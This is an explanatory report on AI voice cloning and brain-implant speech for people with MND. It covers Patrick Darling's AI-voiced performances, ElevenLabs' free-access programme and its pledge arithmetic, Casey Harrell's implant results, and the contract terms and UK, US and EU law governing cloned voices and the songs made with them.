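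Cotton and colleagues object that voice technology separates a voice from the body that produced it while keeping the features that identify the person. They were writing about AI voices in general, two years before Darling's performance, and their argument counts only partly against it. They use "Body", with a capital letter, to mean the source of a sound. Darling's throat and lungs were one source of the voice in London, through the pub and kitchen recordings, and the singers in ElevenLabs' training data were probably others. Cotton and colleagues are particularly concerned about people like these singers, whose voices go into such systems unnoticed. On this view, the voice came from many bodies, but none of them was producing it during the performance.

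In London the voice was a recording and the instruments were live. Singing to a backing track reverses this, so the singer must keep to a fixed tempo but controls everything else about the vocal. Miming is closer to the London performance because the voice is recorded. But a pop star who mimes has sung the song in a studio, whereas no single person ever sang "Ghost of a Man I Never Met" as the audience heard it. Miming also usually involves pretence, and there was none here, in a session about a man who had lost his voice.

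In some ways Darling was more like a songwriter working with another singer. A songwriter can hand over the lyrics, listen to a take and ask for a gentler second verse, much as Darling did with the software. He had already worked this way with his guitarist, using written tablature. But the software sings in a voice that his family recognises, so the line about the tolling bell sounds like Darling talking about himself. If a friend sang it, it would sound like a character's thoughts.

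For the Sound Voice Project, Conway worked with Electrospit on ways to help people without a voice box sing at pitch. Electrospit makes a talk box that musicians wear around the neck. It supplies a musical note, which the wearer shapes into words with the mouth. The result sounds more like an instrument than like the wearer's old voice, but the wearer can change it at any moment. Most people would probably call that singing. If so, whether something counts as singing depends more on control in the moment than on whether the voice sounds like the singer's own.

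| Performance | Voice the audience hears | What the performer controls at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Singing to a backing track | The singer's own | Everything about the vocal except the tempo |
| Miming | The singer's own, from an earlier take | Movements only |
| Writing for another singer | The other singer's | Nothing, once the song starts |
| Singing with a talk box | An instrument, shaped by the wearer's mouth | The words, and the notes if the wearer also plays them |
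| *Sensorium Ex* | An AI voice built from the performer's own sounds | The pace of recorded speech |
| Darling in London | An AI copy of his old singing voice | Nothing in the vocal |

Darling was not singing in the ordinary sense of the word, as he has said himself. It is easier to argue that he was performing, because he appeared with his band, presented a song with his own words in something close to his own voice, and felt like a performer while he did it. Travis can't control his recreated voice either, but Mary Travis told the Kentucky audience that he would "rather be here than anywhere else in the world".

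The distinction matters to other people with MND. SXSW London's programme entry lists leading a chorus among the things illness takes from singers. Someone who reads there that Darling performed live might hope to lead one again, slowing down for a sad verse and speeding up when the audience joins in. The method used in London would instead give them a recording that takes weeks to make and that their friends could learn to play along with.

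## Free access and further performances, March to December 2026

Most people who have lost their voices to MND can get the software for such a recording free. ElevenLabs supplies it through its Impact Program, which also serves charities, teachers and cultural institutions. Plushcap's *ElevenLabs Impact Program 2024*, a summary of a company blog post, dates the launch to August 2024 and names Bridging Voice as an early partner for people with MND. UK applicants used to need a registration code from the MND Association but can now apply on ElevenLabs' website.

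### Who can get a licence

Partner charities decide who qualifies. Leibowitz's *Expanding access* lists them by region and diagnosis. In the UK, the MND Association handles MND and Kennedy's disease, a rare inherited condition that also weakens the speech muscles. Other partners cover stroke, head and neck cancers, cerebral palsy and multiple system atrophy, a degenerative brain disease. Anyone whose country or condition isn't listed can choose "11Labs - UCL", a partnership with University College London that accepts people anywhere in the world with any condition affecting the voice.

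International Alliance of ALS/MND Associations' *How To Apply for the ElevenLabs Impact Program* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The applicant opens a free ElevenLabs account, without entering card details, and selects "Apply for Impact Program".
2. They choose a partner that covers their location and condition.
3. The website drafts an email to that partner. The applicant adds the diagnosis, attaches evidence such as a doctor's letter, and names a speech therapist or another health professional.
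4. After sending the email, they go back to the website and click a button to confirm it. Without that click, the application doesn't go through.
5. The partner approves or rejects the application within a day or two. If it approves, the account becomes a Pro account at the next login.

The medical evidence goes only to the partner, not to ElevenLabs. That separation is less clear for the UCL partnership, because Leibowitz gives Cave as its contact, and Cave also works for ElevenLabs.

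Applicants must already have a condition that has permanently changed their speech. Someone with newly diagnosed MND who still speaks normally would apparently have to wait or pay. This would be a bad rule for voice banking, because waiting spoils the recording, but it does less harm with cloning, provided the person saves some good recordings in the meantime. People with mouth cancer can lose their speech in a single operation, and according to ElevenLabs' *On track to help 1 million people regain their voice*, UK patients with oral, head and neck cancers can get a free licence before that happens.

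The licence lasts five years and can be renewed. Leibowitz promises that nobody will lose their data if it expires. Most people with MND live less than five years after diagnosis, but someone with primary lateral sclerosis, the slow form, could need several renewals.

Therapists can get a free one-year licence, but only to demonstrate voice cloning and support patients. ElevenLabs' *Restoring voices, restoring identity* rules out using the licence to make clones on patients' behalf, so each patient needs their own account. The page also links to a form for manual voice verification. This should help people whose speech has changed too much to pass the automatic check that they own the voice they are uploading.

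### What the licence includes

A Pro licence covers one professional clone and about 600 minutes of generated speech a month. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, that is 90,000 words, or 3,000 a day. A person who types ten words a minute by eye gaze would need five hours a day to use the full allowance.

The free access only partly covers singing. Pro users can train a Finetune, the personal version of the music generator, because ElevenLabs opens that feature to everyone on its Creator plan or above. The newer Vocals feature, which lets people keep one singing voice across many songs, is on ElevenMusic, the company's separate music platform. Leibowitz lists free ElevenMusic access for musicians with voice loss only under the UCL partnership, and tells people to write to Cave for it. A singer who applies through the MND Association therefore gets a speaking voice and some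 music tools, but may have to ask separately for ElevenMusic access.

Music and speech use the same monthly allowance of ElevenLabs credits, so someone who generates many versions of a chorus could, in principle, have fewer credits left for speech. The company also gives no refund for a Finetune that it rejects on copyright grounds, which is a risk for singers whose old recordings are all covers.

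### A million voices

In March 2026 ElevenLabs promoted the programme at SXSW, a festival of music, film and technology in Austin, Texas. ElevenLabs (2026) committed to giving a million people with permanent voice loss free access to its technology, which it valued at $1 billion in kind. The company had already set the goal of a million voices in 2024. The actor Rebecca Gayheart Dane spoke at the festival in memory of her husband, the actor Eric Dane, who had ALS and had recreated his voice with the company's software shortly before he died.

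"In kind" means ElevenLabs is giving away its product instead of money. A billion dollars shared among a million people is $1,000 each, which is hard to reconcile with the prices in ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs*, shown here for the three cheapest paid plans with first-month discounts.

| Plan | Usual monthly price | Five years at list price | Speech a month | Voice cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
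| Starter | $6 | $355 | About 30 minutes | Instant only |
| Creator | $22 | $1,309 | About 121 minutes | Instant and one professional |
| Pro | $99 | $5,940 | About 600 minutes | Instant and one professional |

At list price, $1,000 pays for about ten months of Pro, and five years of Pro for a million people would cost nearly $6 billion. ElevenLabs has not explained its figure. It may have assumed that many people will use the licence for much less than five years, or it may have picked a round number. The valuation is a poor guide to what the programme costs the company, which is mostly computing and staff time.

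By March 2026 the programme had supported about 7,000 people in 49 countries, according to ElevenLabs' *Honoring Eric Dane's Legacy at SXSW*. That is 0.7% of its target of one million people, and at $1,000 per person the support was worth about $7 million. Reaching them took about 19 months, and at the same average rate the remaining 993,000 would take more than 220 years. The rate has probably risen since applications became simpler, but the programme's web page in December 2026 repeated the pledge without giving a newer count. It is also unclear how many of the 7,000 finished making a clone or still use one.

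The reported number of partner organisations has grown much faster, from more than 800 in March to more than 2,500 by November. This is a poor guide to how many people have received voices, because ElevenLabs' directory includes a martial arts club in Mauritius that wants voiceovers for its training videos and a historic district that is updating the audio tour of its covered bridge.

To reach its target of a million, ElevenLabs will need large numbers of people with conditions other than MND, especially stroke and cancer. If MND were as common everywhere as it is in the UK, about 600,000 people worldwide would have it at any one time, and many of them could still speak.

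### What a licence leaves out

Besides the software, Darling relied on old recordings, equipment he could operate and a therapist who spent weeks on the project.

Recordings of speech are easier to find than recordings of singing. MND Association's *Voice banking services* (2025), a chart comparing providers, gives the minimum for an ElevenLabs clone as 30 seconds for the instant kind and ten minutes for the professional kind. People can assemble the ten minutes from up to 100 files, including voicemails and WhatsApp messages. Press reports about Darling's speaking clone also give a figure of ten minutes, which suggests he may have the professional kind. ElevenLabs offers to put people in touch with trained volunteers who will clean up their recordings for free, but it describes this as a service for voice clones and doesn't mention singing.

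The user then needs a phone, tablet or computer that can run the voice, plus an eye-gaze camera or a switch if they can't use their hands. ElevenLabs has its own free apps, and its voices also work in several established communication apps, such as Grid 3 and Predictable. The voices need an internet connection to say anything new, but users can download phrases they have already generated and play them offline. A rival service on the chart, Acapela's My Own Voice, works entirely offline, which could matter more than sound quality to someone who has to call for help during a power cut.

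A free licence does not cover assessment, equipment or technical help. The MND Association's *Voice banking and message banking* (2026), an information sheet that Cave helped to review, advises people to ask their GP to refer them to a speech therapist, who can assess which aids would suit them and should be able to provide equipment. The charity can sometimes help with funding. It also warns that people may need a friend or relative to download software, log in and sort out technical problems.

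The shortage of people's time is much worse for singing. Darling and Cave spent about six weeks on one song. If 1% of the promised million people wanted a song made with the same care, that would be 10,000 songs. One therapist working on them one after another would need more than 1,100 years, and a thousand therapists would need a little over a year.

This somewhat overstates the problem. The project was spread over six weeks rather than taking six weeks of continuous work, and Cave could presumably help several singers at once. Darling's was also an early attempt, and the software has since improved. Mulliner describes a tool called Voice-to-Song that turns a single voice recording into a finished track in seconds. But someone still has to find and clean the recordings, listen to the generated versions and decide what is wrong with them.

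### SXSW London

Darling made his second appearance with the recreated voice at SXSW London on 3 June 2026, 16 weeks after the first. He and The Ceili House Band introduced a new song, "Polish Girl with the Irish Heart". He also gave an interview through his speaking clone. Cave reports that a packed audience danced and sang along.

The festival programme lists Darling's performance at "Abbey Road Studio Four @ 93 Feet East". Abbey Road Studios (2026) describes Studio Four as a two-day pop-up at that venue, in Brick Lane. Cave writes that Darling "stood on stage at Abbey Road Studios", but Darling can no longer stand, and the studios are in St John's Wood. Abbey Road ran the event and announced ElevenLabs, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies demonstrating music technology there.

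SXSW London scheduled the performance for 20 minutes in the venue's main bar, starting at 11:45. It was to follow a 45-minute workshop on inclusivity, technology and music, with Cave and the band, in a room called REDD Labs. SXSW London warns in the workshop's entry that people could reach the room only by stairs, which would have excluded wheelchair users. Cave describes the performance and interview as parts of the workshop, so it is unclear whether Darling, who uses a wheelchair, was due to go into the room, or whether the organisers moved the session.

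Cave also writes that the technology allowed Darling "to sing live once again", but the vocal was probably a recording, as in February, because no account suggests that the method had changed.

### A voice that Abdi Omar designed

Abdi Omar, a rapper from Tottenham in north London, performed at the same event. He has cerebral palsy, a group of conditions caused by damage to the developing brain, which can affect speech from the start of life. His new track, "Limitless Minds", used Eleven Music and a voice he designed himself, with a north London accent.

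Cave calls this a "custom voice clone", but he describes Omar as designing a voice rather than recovering one. Omar may have used ElevenLabs' Voice Design feature, which makes a new voice from a written description. Cave doesn't explain how the voice was made or whether it contains any of Omar's own sounds.

Designing a voice doesn't require old recordings, so it could help people who have never spoken clearly, as well as those whose recordings are lost. Darling's family can compare his recreated voice with the one they remember. Nobody can make that comparison for Omar's designed voice, so only he can judge whether it is right. Its accent reflects where he comes from, but another rapper could design a very similar voice, whereas Darling's was recreated from recordings of him.

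The MND Association says people who can't bank their own voices can also ask a friend or relative with a similar accent to record theirs. It advises talking to the family first, since a partner may not like hearing someone else's voice. A designed voice avoids this problem because it needn't sound like anyone the family knows.

### Darling's album and tour

AudioShake reports that Darling is planning an album and a tour. After the June event, Cave wrote that Darling would soon record more music at Abbey Road Studios. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of an album release or tour dates.

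An album of ten songs at six weeks each would take 60 weeks, though later songs should go faster now that the voice exists. Darling may also need to rebuild the voice for the newer music model first. A tour may be easier in one respect, because the vocals would already be finished and the band has twice played along with a recording. But Darling's illness is advanced, and he needs accessible venues.

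AudioShake says Cave is working to build singing voices in more than 70 languages, including Hindi and Spanish, for other patients who have old recordings of themselves singing. It doesn't say how many are finished.

### A choir recording in December

On 2 December 2026 the Yorkshire Post reported on a charity version of "Stay Another Day", the 1994 Christmas hit by the boy band East 17. One of the singers is Nonhlanhla Malinga, from Ilkley in West Yorkshire, who lost her speech to MND. Good News For The UK's *Ilkley woman with MND features on charity recording using AI-restored voice* (2026), an AI-written summary of the story, explains that the project used old audio recordings to let her and other choir members sing again. The project was also meant to preserve their voices for their families.

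The summary omits the organiser, the software, the number of singers and whether the others also have MND. It includes the original story's headline, "I've got my voice back", which suggests that Malinga was pleased with the result.

A choir singing a well-known song poses a different technical problem from Darling's, because everyone has to follow the same tune and come in together, and listeners will notice at once if the melody is wrong. A music generator that invents its own tune is poorly suited to this task. The producers may have used singing voice synthesis from a written score, or singing voice conversion, in which case somebody else would have sung Malinga's part first, as James Dupré did for Randy Travis.

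## Singing through brain implants, 2025 and 2026

A brain implant can let someone control a synthetic voice in real time, which Darling could not do in London. People with MND who can no longer speak can still try to, and the attempt produces activity in the part of the brain that controls the speech muscles. A brain-computer interface records this activity, and software turns it into text or sound.

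Researchers were already turning brain signals directly into sound in 2009, when *A Wireless Brain-Machine Interface for Real-Time Speech Synthesis* described a volunteer who was almost completely paralysed but fully aware. The volunteer steered a synthesiser from one vowel to another by trying to speak, and heard the result within 50 milliseconds. With practice, the share of attempts that reached the right vowel rose from 45% to 70%. The system could make only vowels, so it couldn't produce words.

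Casey Harrell, a former climate campaigner with ALS, joined a clinical trial called BrainGate2 in 2023, when he was 45. He could still make sounds and mouth words, but listeners understood only about 4% of what he said.

### From attempted speech to sound

That summer David Brandman, a neurosurgeon at the University of California, Davis, placed four small grids of electrodes in the left side of Harrell's brain. Each grid has 64 electrodes, 1.5 millimetres long, for a total of 256. The grids sit in the speech area of the precentral gyrus, a fold of the brain that controls movement. Wires run under the scalp to two metal sockets on the skull, which stick out through the skin so a carer can plug in the cables.

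Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) found in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* that the signals from this region hadn't faded as the disease advanced, even though ALS kills the upper motor neurones that begin there. More than 90% of the electrodes on each grid could still pick up the electrical pulses of nearby neurones more than 19 months after the operation.

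For each brief slice of time, software reduces the signal from each electrode to two numbers, the pulse count and the signal's strength in the frequency range where pulses occur. The 256 electrodes therefore supply 512 numbers per slice.

A neural network processes these signals in steps of 10 milliseconds and predicts the sound Harrell is trying to make at that moment. It uses only signals that have already arrived. Because it predicts sounds rather than words, Harrell can say "hmm" or a word he has just made up. As in singing voice synthesis, a vocoder then turns the predictions into sound.

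The University of California's *Brain2voice 2.0* describes a newer version of the decoder and names LPCNet as a suitable vocoder because it needs little computing power. Standard LPCNet takes 20 numbers for every 10 milliseconds of sound. Eighteen describe the tone and two describe the pitch, so changing the pitch numbers can move a vowel to a new note without turning it into a different vowel. Predicting speech sounds and short audio codes alongside these numbers helps the newer decoder learn.

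Training the network was difficult because it needed examples of brain activity paired with the right sound, which Harrell couldn't make. The researchers showed him sentences on a screen, asked him to try to say them, and matched his brain activity to the speech sounds he was attempting at each moment. Maitreyee Wairagkar, who led the work, says in UC Davis' *First-of-its-kind technology helps man with ALS ‘speak’ in real time* that the main barrier had been not knowing exactly when and how someone is trying to speak.

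The team made the voice resemble Harrell's by training software on interviews he had recorded before his illness, much as people do to clone a speaking voice. The timbre comes from those recordings, while the timing and pitch come from his current brain activity.

### Harrell's first melodies

Wairagkar and her colleagues published their results in *Nature* in June 2025. Scientific American's *Brain Implant Lets Man with ALS Speak and Sing* reports that the voice followed the brain activity within 10 milliseconds, while UC Davis gives a delay of 25 milliseconds. The shorter figure probably covers only the decoding. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review of the field, puts the processing time for each 10-millisecond step at under 10 milliseconds, and the loudspeaker and its software would add to that.

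Either delay is much shorter than in earlier systems, which took up to three seconds or waited for the end of a sentence. Earlier in 2025 a team from Berkeley and San Francisco had produced speech in steps of 80 milliseconds. One of the team's leaders, quoted by Ellery for the University of California, called this "near-synchronous". But *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), another review, points out that the length of a step is only part of the delay.

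The Davis team tested how well people could understand Harrell's new voice by having him attempt 956 sentences and asking listeners to write down what they heard. The usual score for this is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the listener got wrong, D the number they missed, I the number they added and N the number in the original sentence. If Harrell tried to say "can you turn on the air conditioning" and the listener heard "can you turn the hair conditioning", they would have missed "on" and got "air" wrong, so the rate would be 2/7, or 29%.

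The median error rate was 43.75%, so listeners typically understood about 56% of the words, which UC Davis rounds up to "almost 60%". This is a large improvement on 4%, but conversation would still be difficult. When listeners had to pick the right sentence from a list of six, they succeeded 94.34% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. This test is easier because a listener who catches two or three words can often rule out the other five sentences.

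Harrell could also turn a statement into a question and choose which word to stress. In "I want tea", he might stress "I" to claim the last cup or "tea" to refuse coffee. Earlier implants had produced only flat speech.

Harrell then used the same control of pitch to sing short melodies, humming notes at three pitches. That is enough for "Hot Cross Buns" but not for "Happy Birthday", which needs eight. Three pitches also don't allow slides between notes, or the habit of singing a chorus slightly sharp. But Harrell produced the notes himself and could hear them as he did. He told the researchers that the voice made him feel happy and felt like his "real voice".

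Christian Herff, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University who was not involved in the study, called continuous speech of this kind "the holy grail" of the field. But Sergey Stavisky, the study's senior author, calls the system a "proof of concept" in *A neural brain implant provides near instantaneous speech* and suggests that more electrodes would make its speech clearer.

### What was new in 2026

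Clarity improved without more electrodes. In November 2026 The Straits Times reported that the Davis team had reanalysed its data and raised the share of words that listeners understood to 94%. This test was much harder than the one that produced 94.34% the year before, because listeners no longer had six sentences to choose from. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* gives average error rates of 5.24% and 5.65% for two versions of the new decoder.

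The University of California, which has applied for a patent on the decoder, advertises speech that is "at least 8-fold" more intelligible than before. The claim makes sense only as a comparison of error rates, which fell from 43.75% to 5.24%, a little over eightfold. The share of words that listeners understood less than doubled, from about 56% to about 95%. The comparison is rough because the older figure is a median and the newer one an average.

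The researchers got the new result by running the decoder on recorded signals, so Harrell did not hear this voice as he spoke. The decoder used only signals that would have been available at each moment, and it produced sound every 10 milliseconds, so it ought to be fast enough to work live. In live use, Harrell might learn to correct its mistakes, as the volunteer did with vowels in 2009, or an odd sound might distract him.

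Harrell's long record of home use comes from a different program, which turns his attempted speech into text. Every 80 milliseconds, it estimates which speech sounds he is attempting, and language models turn these into words on a screen. At the end of a sentence, he can have a synthetic version of his old voice read it aloud. Tech Times UK's *Brain Implant Helps ALS Patient Speak Again* (2026) reports that this lets him show his daughter Aya, who barely remembers his natural speech, how he used to sound.

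Card and colleagues describe more than 3,800 hours of home use over nearly two years, including time when the system was on but idle. Harrell communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with 6.3 when he typed with a head-controlled mouse. At first a researcher had to set up the equipment. Once his carers could do it, he used the implant on 364 of 397 days. He told the team which sentences were right:

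- 53.3% were correct straight away.
- 12.9% were correct after he edited them.
- 26.1% were "mostly correct", which he took to mean that about two-thirds of the words were right.

These add up to the 92% quoted in press reports. In tests where he copied sentences from a screen, the latest version got 99.2% of words right. Neither figure measures how well the instant voice would work at home, although the implant's long life is good news for both programs.

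The Straits Times also described a second participant, a 58-year-old trained singer known as T21, whose voice ALS had gradually silenced. The team restored tone and pitch to her voice, and she sang a musical scale and cried with joy. A full scale has eight notes, so this would be a clear advance on Harrell's three pitches. A song would still be harder, because its notes can jump between distant pitches instead of moving one step at a time in a familiar order.

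It is unclear whether T21 produced the scale live or the researchers made it from recorded signals afterwards. If they made it afterwards, the recording shows that her brain activity contained enough information about pitch to produce a scale, but not that she could keep a tune going while listening to herself.

| Result | Participant | Live, or from recorded signals? |
|---|---|---|
| A voice with about 56% of words understood | Harrell | Live |
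| Questions, emphasis and melodies at three pitches | Harrell | Live |
| A voice with about 94% of words understood | Harrell | Recorded signals |
| Nearly two years of communication at home | Harrell | Live, but as text with optional speech afterwards |
| A musical scale | T21 | Unclear |

### Direct control and a finished recording

Darling's song has a complete melody, but he couldn't change any of it on stage, whereas Harrell's implant let him control each of his very few notes as it sounded. With a good enough implant, a band could follow the singer again instead of a recording.

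The delay is already short enough to keep time with a band. At 120 beats a minute, a beat lasts 500 milliseconds, so delays of 10 and 25 milliseconds are 2% and 5% of a beat. Sound takes about 10 milliseconds to travel three and a half metres, so musicians on opposite sides of a stage already cope with similar delays. Harrell's text program would be too slow, because it typically takes 1.8 seconds to finalise a sentence after he finishes it, and the band would be more than three beats ahead before the voice started.

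Even with a quick response, the singer has to attempt the words fast enough to keep up with the song. In the copying tests, Harrell averaged about 31 words a minute when he tried to speak aloud. At that rate each word takes almost two seconds, or nearly four beats at 120 beats a minute. He reached about 50 words a minute by mouthing the words silently, which he also found less tiring. Those tests involved speech, and singing might be faster or slower. But most folk songs would probably be too fast for him, so the band would have to choose a slow one.

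For now, a finished recording is also likely to sound much better than live singing through an implant. Darling and Cave could spend weeks discarding bad versions, while a singer using an implant live gets one attempt. Researchers have mainly tested whether listeners can understand the implant's voice, which matters more in conversation at home than at a concert where the words appear on a screen. An audience would care more about whether the notes were in tune and the vowels pleasant, and word error rate doesn't measure either.

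The greatest difference is that Harrell's singing voice required brain surgery, while Darling's required old videos and a computer. Brain surgery carries a risk of bleeding and infection, and sockets that pass through the skin need care for as long as they stay in. The BrainGate2 trial is still assessing the safety of implants like Harrell's. His carers spend about 20 minutes each day setting up the system, which runs on four computers on a large cart. He can move it around the house but can't take it out of the house.

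### What outside experts want next

Experts who commented on the November results said the researchers still need to test the new voice in real time and build a system that fits entirely inside the body. The Davis researchers call what they have "real communication". This is fair for the text program, which Harrell has chosen over his other aids and which has helped him keep working, but it is premature for the 94% voice because no one has yet held a conversation with it.

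Card and colleagues accept most of the criticism of the hardware. They list the wires through the skin, the daily setup and the bulky computers as limitations, and name wireless or fully implanted systems as the next step. They argue that most of the computing equipment is there for research and that a product could be much smaller.

*Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*, a review by outside researchers, praises the instant voice for staying quiet when the user coughs or other people are talking, but says the voice's long-term usability remains to be shown. The home study partly addresses this concern. Harrell's signals stayed usable for more than 19 months, but he was using them to write rather than to produce the instant voice.

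Another limitation is the small number of participants. The 2025 results came from Harrell alone, and UC Davis acknowledged that the team would have to repeat them with more people, including some who had lost their speech to a stroke. T21 is the second participant, and she and Harrell both have ALS. T21 is also a trained singer and may be unusually good at imagining and attempting an exact pitch.

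Stavisky expects the next gains to come from companies building larger implants. In 2025 he pointed to Paradromics, a Texas company with a 1,600-electrode system, which was seeking permission for a speech-implant trial that Brandman was to lead. More electrodes should let a decoder distinguish more sounds and pitches, though nobody knows how many it takes to sing in tune. Stavisky, Brandman and Wairagkar are the inventors on the university's patent application, so they have both a financial and a scientific interest in the answer.

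## Who controls a cloned voice and the songs made with it

The programme entry for Darling's June appearance at SXSW London includes the line "Patrick owns his voice and the music he creates". It doesn't mention a contract, and ElevenLabs hasn't published one. He may have a private agreement, since he worked with a member of the company's staff. Anyone else who clones a voice with ElevenLabs gets the standard terms, which are more complicated than simple ownership.

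### What the terms give and take

ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* (2025) covers UK residents as well as people in the EU. It dates from 4 August 2025, the day before Eleven Music launched, and the company may have revised it since. Customers keep all their rights in the recordings they upload and the audio they generate, "as between you and ElevenLabs", so the company doesn't claim the song. The clause can't give a customer any rights against a former bandmate, a record label or an impersonator.

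In return, the customer lets ElevenLabs copy, adapt, publish and perform the uploaded recordings, including the voice in them, to run and improve its services and develop new ones. The company pays nothing for this licence, can pass it on to others and keeps it permanently. A second licence covers the clone on the same conditions. ElevenLabs promises not to "commercialize your voice on a standalone basis" without permission, which should stop it from selling Darling's voice as a product. But the terms don't define "standalone", so the promise might not cover a product that drew on thousands of customers' voices at once.

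Customers can delete a clone and opt out of having their recordings used for training. Opting out doesn't undo training that has already happened, so a cautious person would do it before uploading anything.

ElevenLabs needs a licence to use a singer's recordings because it can't process them without copying them, but it doesn't obviously need a permanent one. ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* (2024) limited the licence to "the duration set out in these Terms", and the licence also covered the audio that customers generated. The 2025 version made the licence permanent but no longer covered generated audio. ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026), the current version for most other countries, includes a permanent licence to both the recordings and the generated audio. An American singer therefore gives the company permanent rights to use the finished song, while a British singer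 under the 2025 terms does not.

It is less clear whether someone with a free licence can sell their music. The general terms limit anyone who uses the service for free to non-commercial use. However, the free licence for people with voice loss gives them a Pro account, and ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* (2026) let Pro customers put songs on streaming platforms and use them commercially. If the two conflict, the music terms take priority, which favours the singer, but neither document mentions the free licences. Anyone planning to sell an album, as Darling is, should get written permission.

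Even paying Pro customers can't use their songs in film, television or radio. Only the most expensive business plan allows that, although ElevenLabs advertises the generator as cleared for "nearly all commercial uses, from film and television to podcasts". The radio ban could matter a lot to a folk singer. A song keeps the permissions of the plan the customer made it on, so one made on Pro can stay on streaming platforms after the licence ends.

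### A voice that stays in the account

Darling can't take his clone to another company. According to ElevenLabs' *Can I export my voice clones?*, customers can use a clone in other companies' apps, but those apps have to request the audio from ElevenLabs each time. ElevenLabs advises people to keep their original recordings in case they need to rebuild the clone, and warns that a new clone will sound slightly different even if made from the same audio.

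Access also depends on the plan. ElevenLabs' *What happens to my cloned voices when I downgrade the tier?* explains that if a customer moves to a cheaper plan without professional voice cloning, their professional clone stays in the account, but they can't use it until they upgrade again. Leibowitz's promise that nobody will lose data when a free licence expires may therefore mean only that the clone will be kept, not that it will remain usable.

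If ElevenLabs withdraws a service, the 2025 UK terms require it to warn customers of any change that would seriously harm them and to refund whatever they have paid in advance, which would be nothing for someone with a free licence. Elsewhere, ElevenLabs can end a service without notice or liability, and it limits compensation to the greater of $100 and what the customer paid over the past year. UK consumers can claim foreseeable losses in their local courts, but the $100 limit applies to business losses, which could include a musician's lost sales.

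The rule against customers sharing their login details is particularly awkward for disabled people, because many people with advanced MND need a relative or carer to log in for them. ElevenLabs' *Who has access to my voices?* describes a partial solution, in which the owner of a professional clone shares it with another person's account.

Keeping copies of the original recordings outside ElevenLabs protects against most of these problems. Bridging Voice, the American charity, recommends making an ordinary banked voice as well as a clone. The banked voice is installed on the communication aid, so it doesn't depend on an ElevenLabs account. No equivalent exists for singing, so Darling's best backup is the finished songs and their separate vocal tracks.

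### Voices in UK law

UK law does not treat a person's voice as their property. Copyright protects recordings, lyrics and tunes, but not the sound of a voice. Data protection law gives living people some control over recordings that identify them. Someone whose voice is copied for an advertisement might also sue for passing off, which means misleading the public into thinking that a person or business is connected with a product. They would have to show that they have a reputation, that the advertisement misled people and that it caused damage.

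The European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, notes that claims for passing off or trade mark infringement may help well-known artists. Darling's nearly 400 performances with the band might give him enough of a reputation in Bristol for such a claim. A retired teacher with MND would have a much weaker case, even if an impostor had copied her voice perfectly.

The UK government accepts in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) that existing law doesn't cover every replica made without consent. It proposes to explore options including a new personality right, which would give people control over copies of their voice or face. A House of Lords committee had criticised the lack of such a right, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report*.

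The government planned to open a consultation on digital replicas in summer 2026, but on 13 October the chair of the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee was still asking the minister when it would start and even which department was responsible (*AI and copyright*, 2026). In a letter on 30 November, actors including Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet called for personality rights that would protect the public as well as performers. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) reports that more than 5,000 members of the actors' union Equity signed, by the union's count. The letter's claim that there are "no protections in place" goes too far, but most people would struggle to use the protections that exist.

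In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, the MP Chi Onwurah proposes a narrower law, a bill that would ban anyone from creating a digital twin of a person without that person's explicit consent. Consent could be a statement or a "clear affirmative action", so someone who types with their eyes could give it. But the draft defines a digital twin as a simulation of a person's appearance or thinking, so the ban may not cover a voice clone that only reads out typed words.

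A new right would need careful wording to help people with MND. If it required spoken consent, it would exclude many of them. It would also add little to what they have now if they could sign it away permanently in a software company's standard terms.

### The United States and the EU

In the US, legal protection for voices varies by state. Terms.law's *What ElevenLabs's Terms Actually Say*, a guide by a California lawyer, reports that at least 12 states have laws on voice cloning. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's voice, including a simulation of it, against unauthorised commercial use. A California law from the same year cancels certain vague contract clauses that let an employer replace a performer with a digital replica. That law covers contracts for someone's work, so it probably doesn't affect the terms of a software account.

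The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would give people an inheritable federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. That right could fill gaps in state laws, since a fraudster, a victim and a software company may be in three different states.

The EU has focused on making sure listeners know when audio is artificial. Compound's *ElevenLabs DPA and GDPR review for companies in Germany* identifies Article 50 of the EU's AI Act as the rule that applies to cloned voices. Article 50 requires companies that supply generators to mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it. People who publish a deepfake, meaning an imitation that could pass as genuine, must disclose that it is artificial. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed more time for generators already on sale.

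For an obviously artistic work, the disclosure only has to be made in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. If Darling toured in Ireland, a line in the concert programme might be enough. The duty to disclose doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use, so he wouldn't have to say that his voice was synthetic in everyday conversation.

The UK has no general duty to label AI-generated content. ElevenLabs may mark its music as AI-generated, but it doesn't guarantee that any song will carry a watermark and leaves customers responsible for any disclosure the law requires.

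### Who owns the song

The law treats several parts of "Ghost of a Man I Never Met" separately. Darling wrote the lyrics, so he owns their copyright unless he has transferred it. Ownership of the tune is harder to determine because he made it with Eleven Music, and it isn't known how much of it is his work.

Since 1988 UK law has protected works that a computer generates without a human author, treating whoever arranged for their creation as the author. The UK government now plans to remove this protection but keep copyright in works that people create with AI's help. If Darling's choices over six weeks shaped the tune enough, it will still count as his. If the software composed it and he only picked his favourite version, the words would stay protected, but the tune could eventually lose protection, and someone could then legally set new lyrics to it.

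A US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025 that a work needs a human author to have copyright, according to Terms.law. A person's own contributions to a partly AI-generated work may still qualify.

| Part of the song | Likely position in the UK | Likely position in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | Darling's copyright | Darling's copyright |
| Tune and arrangement | Darling's if he shaped them enough; otherwise dependent on a protection due to be removed | Protected only as far as a human created them |
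| Recording with the AI vocal | Belongs to whoever arranged for it to be made, probably Darling | Uncertain, because nobody sang the vocal |
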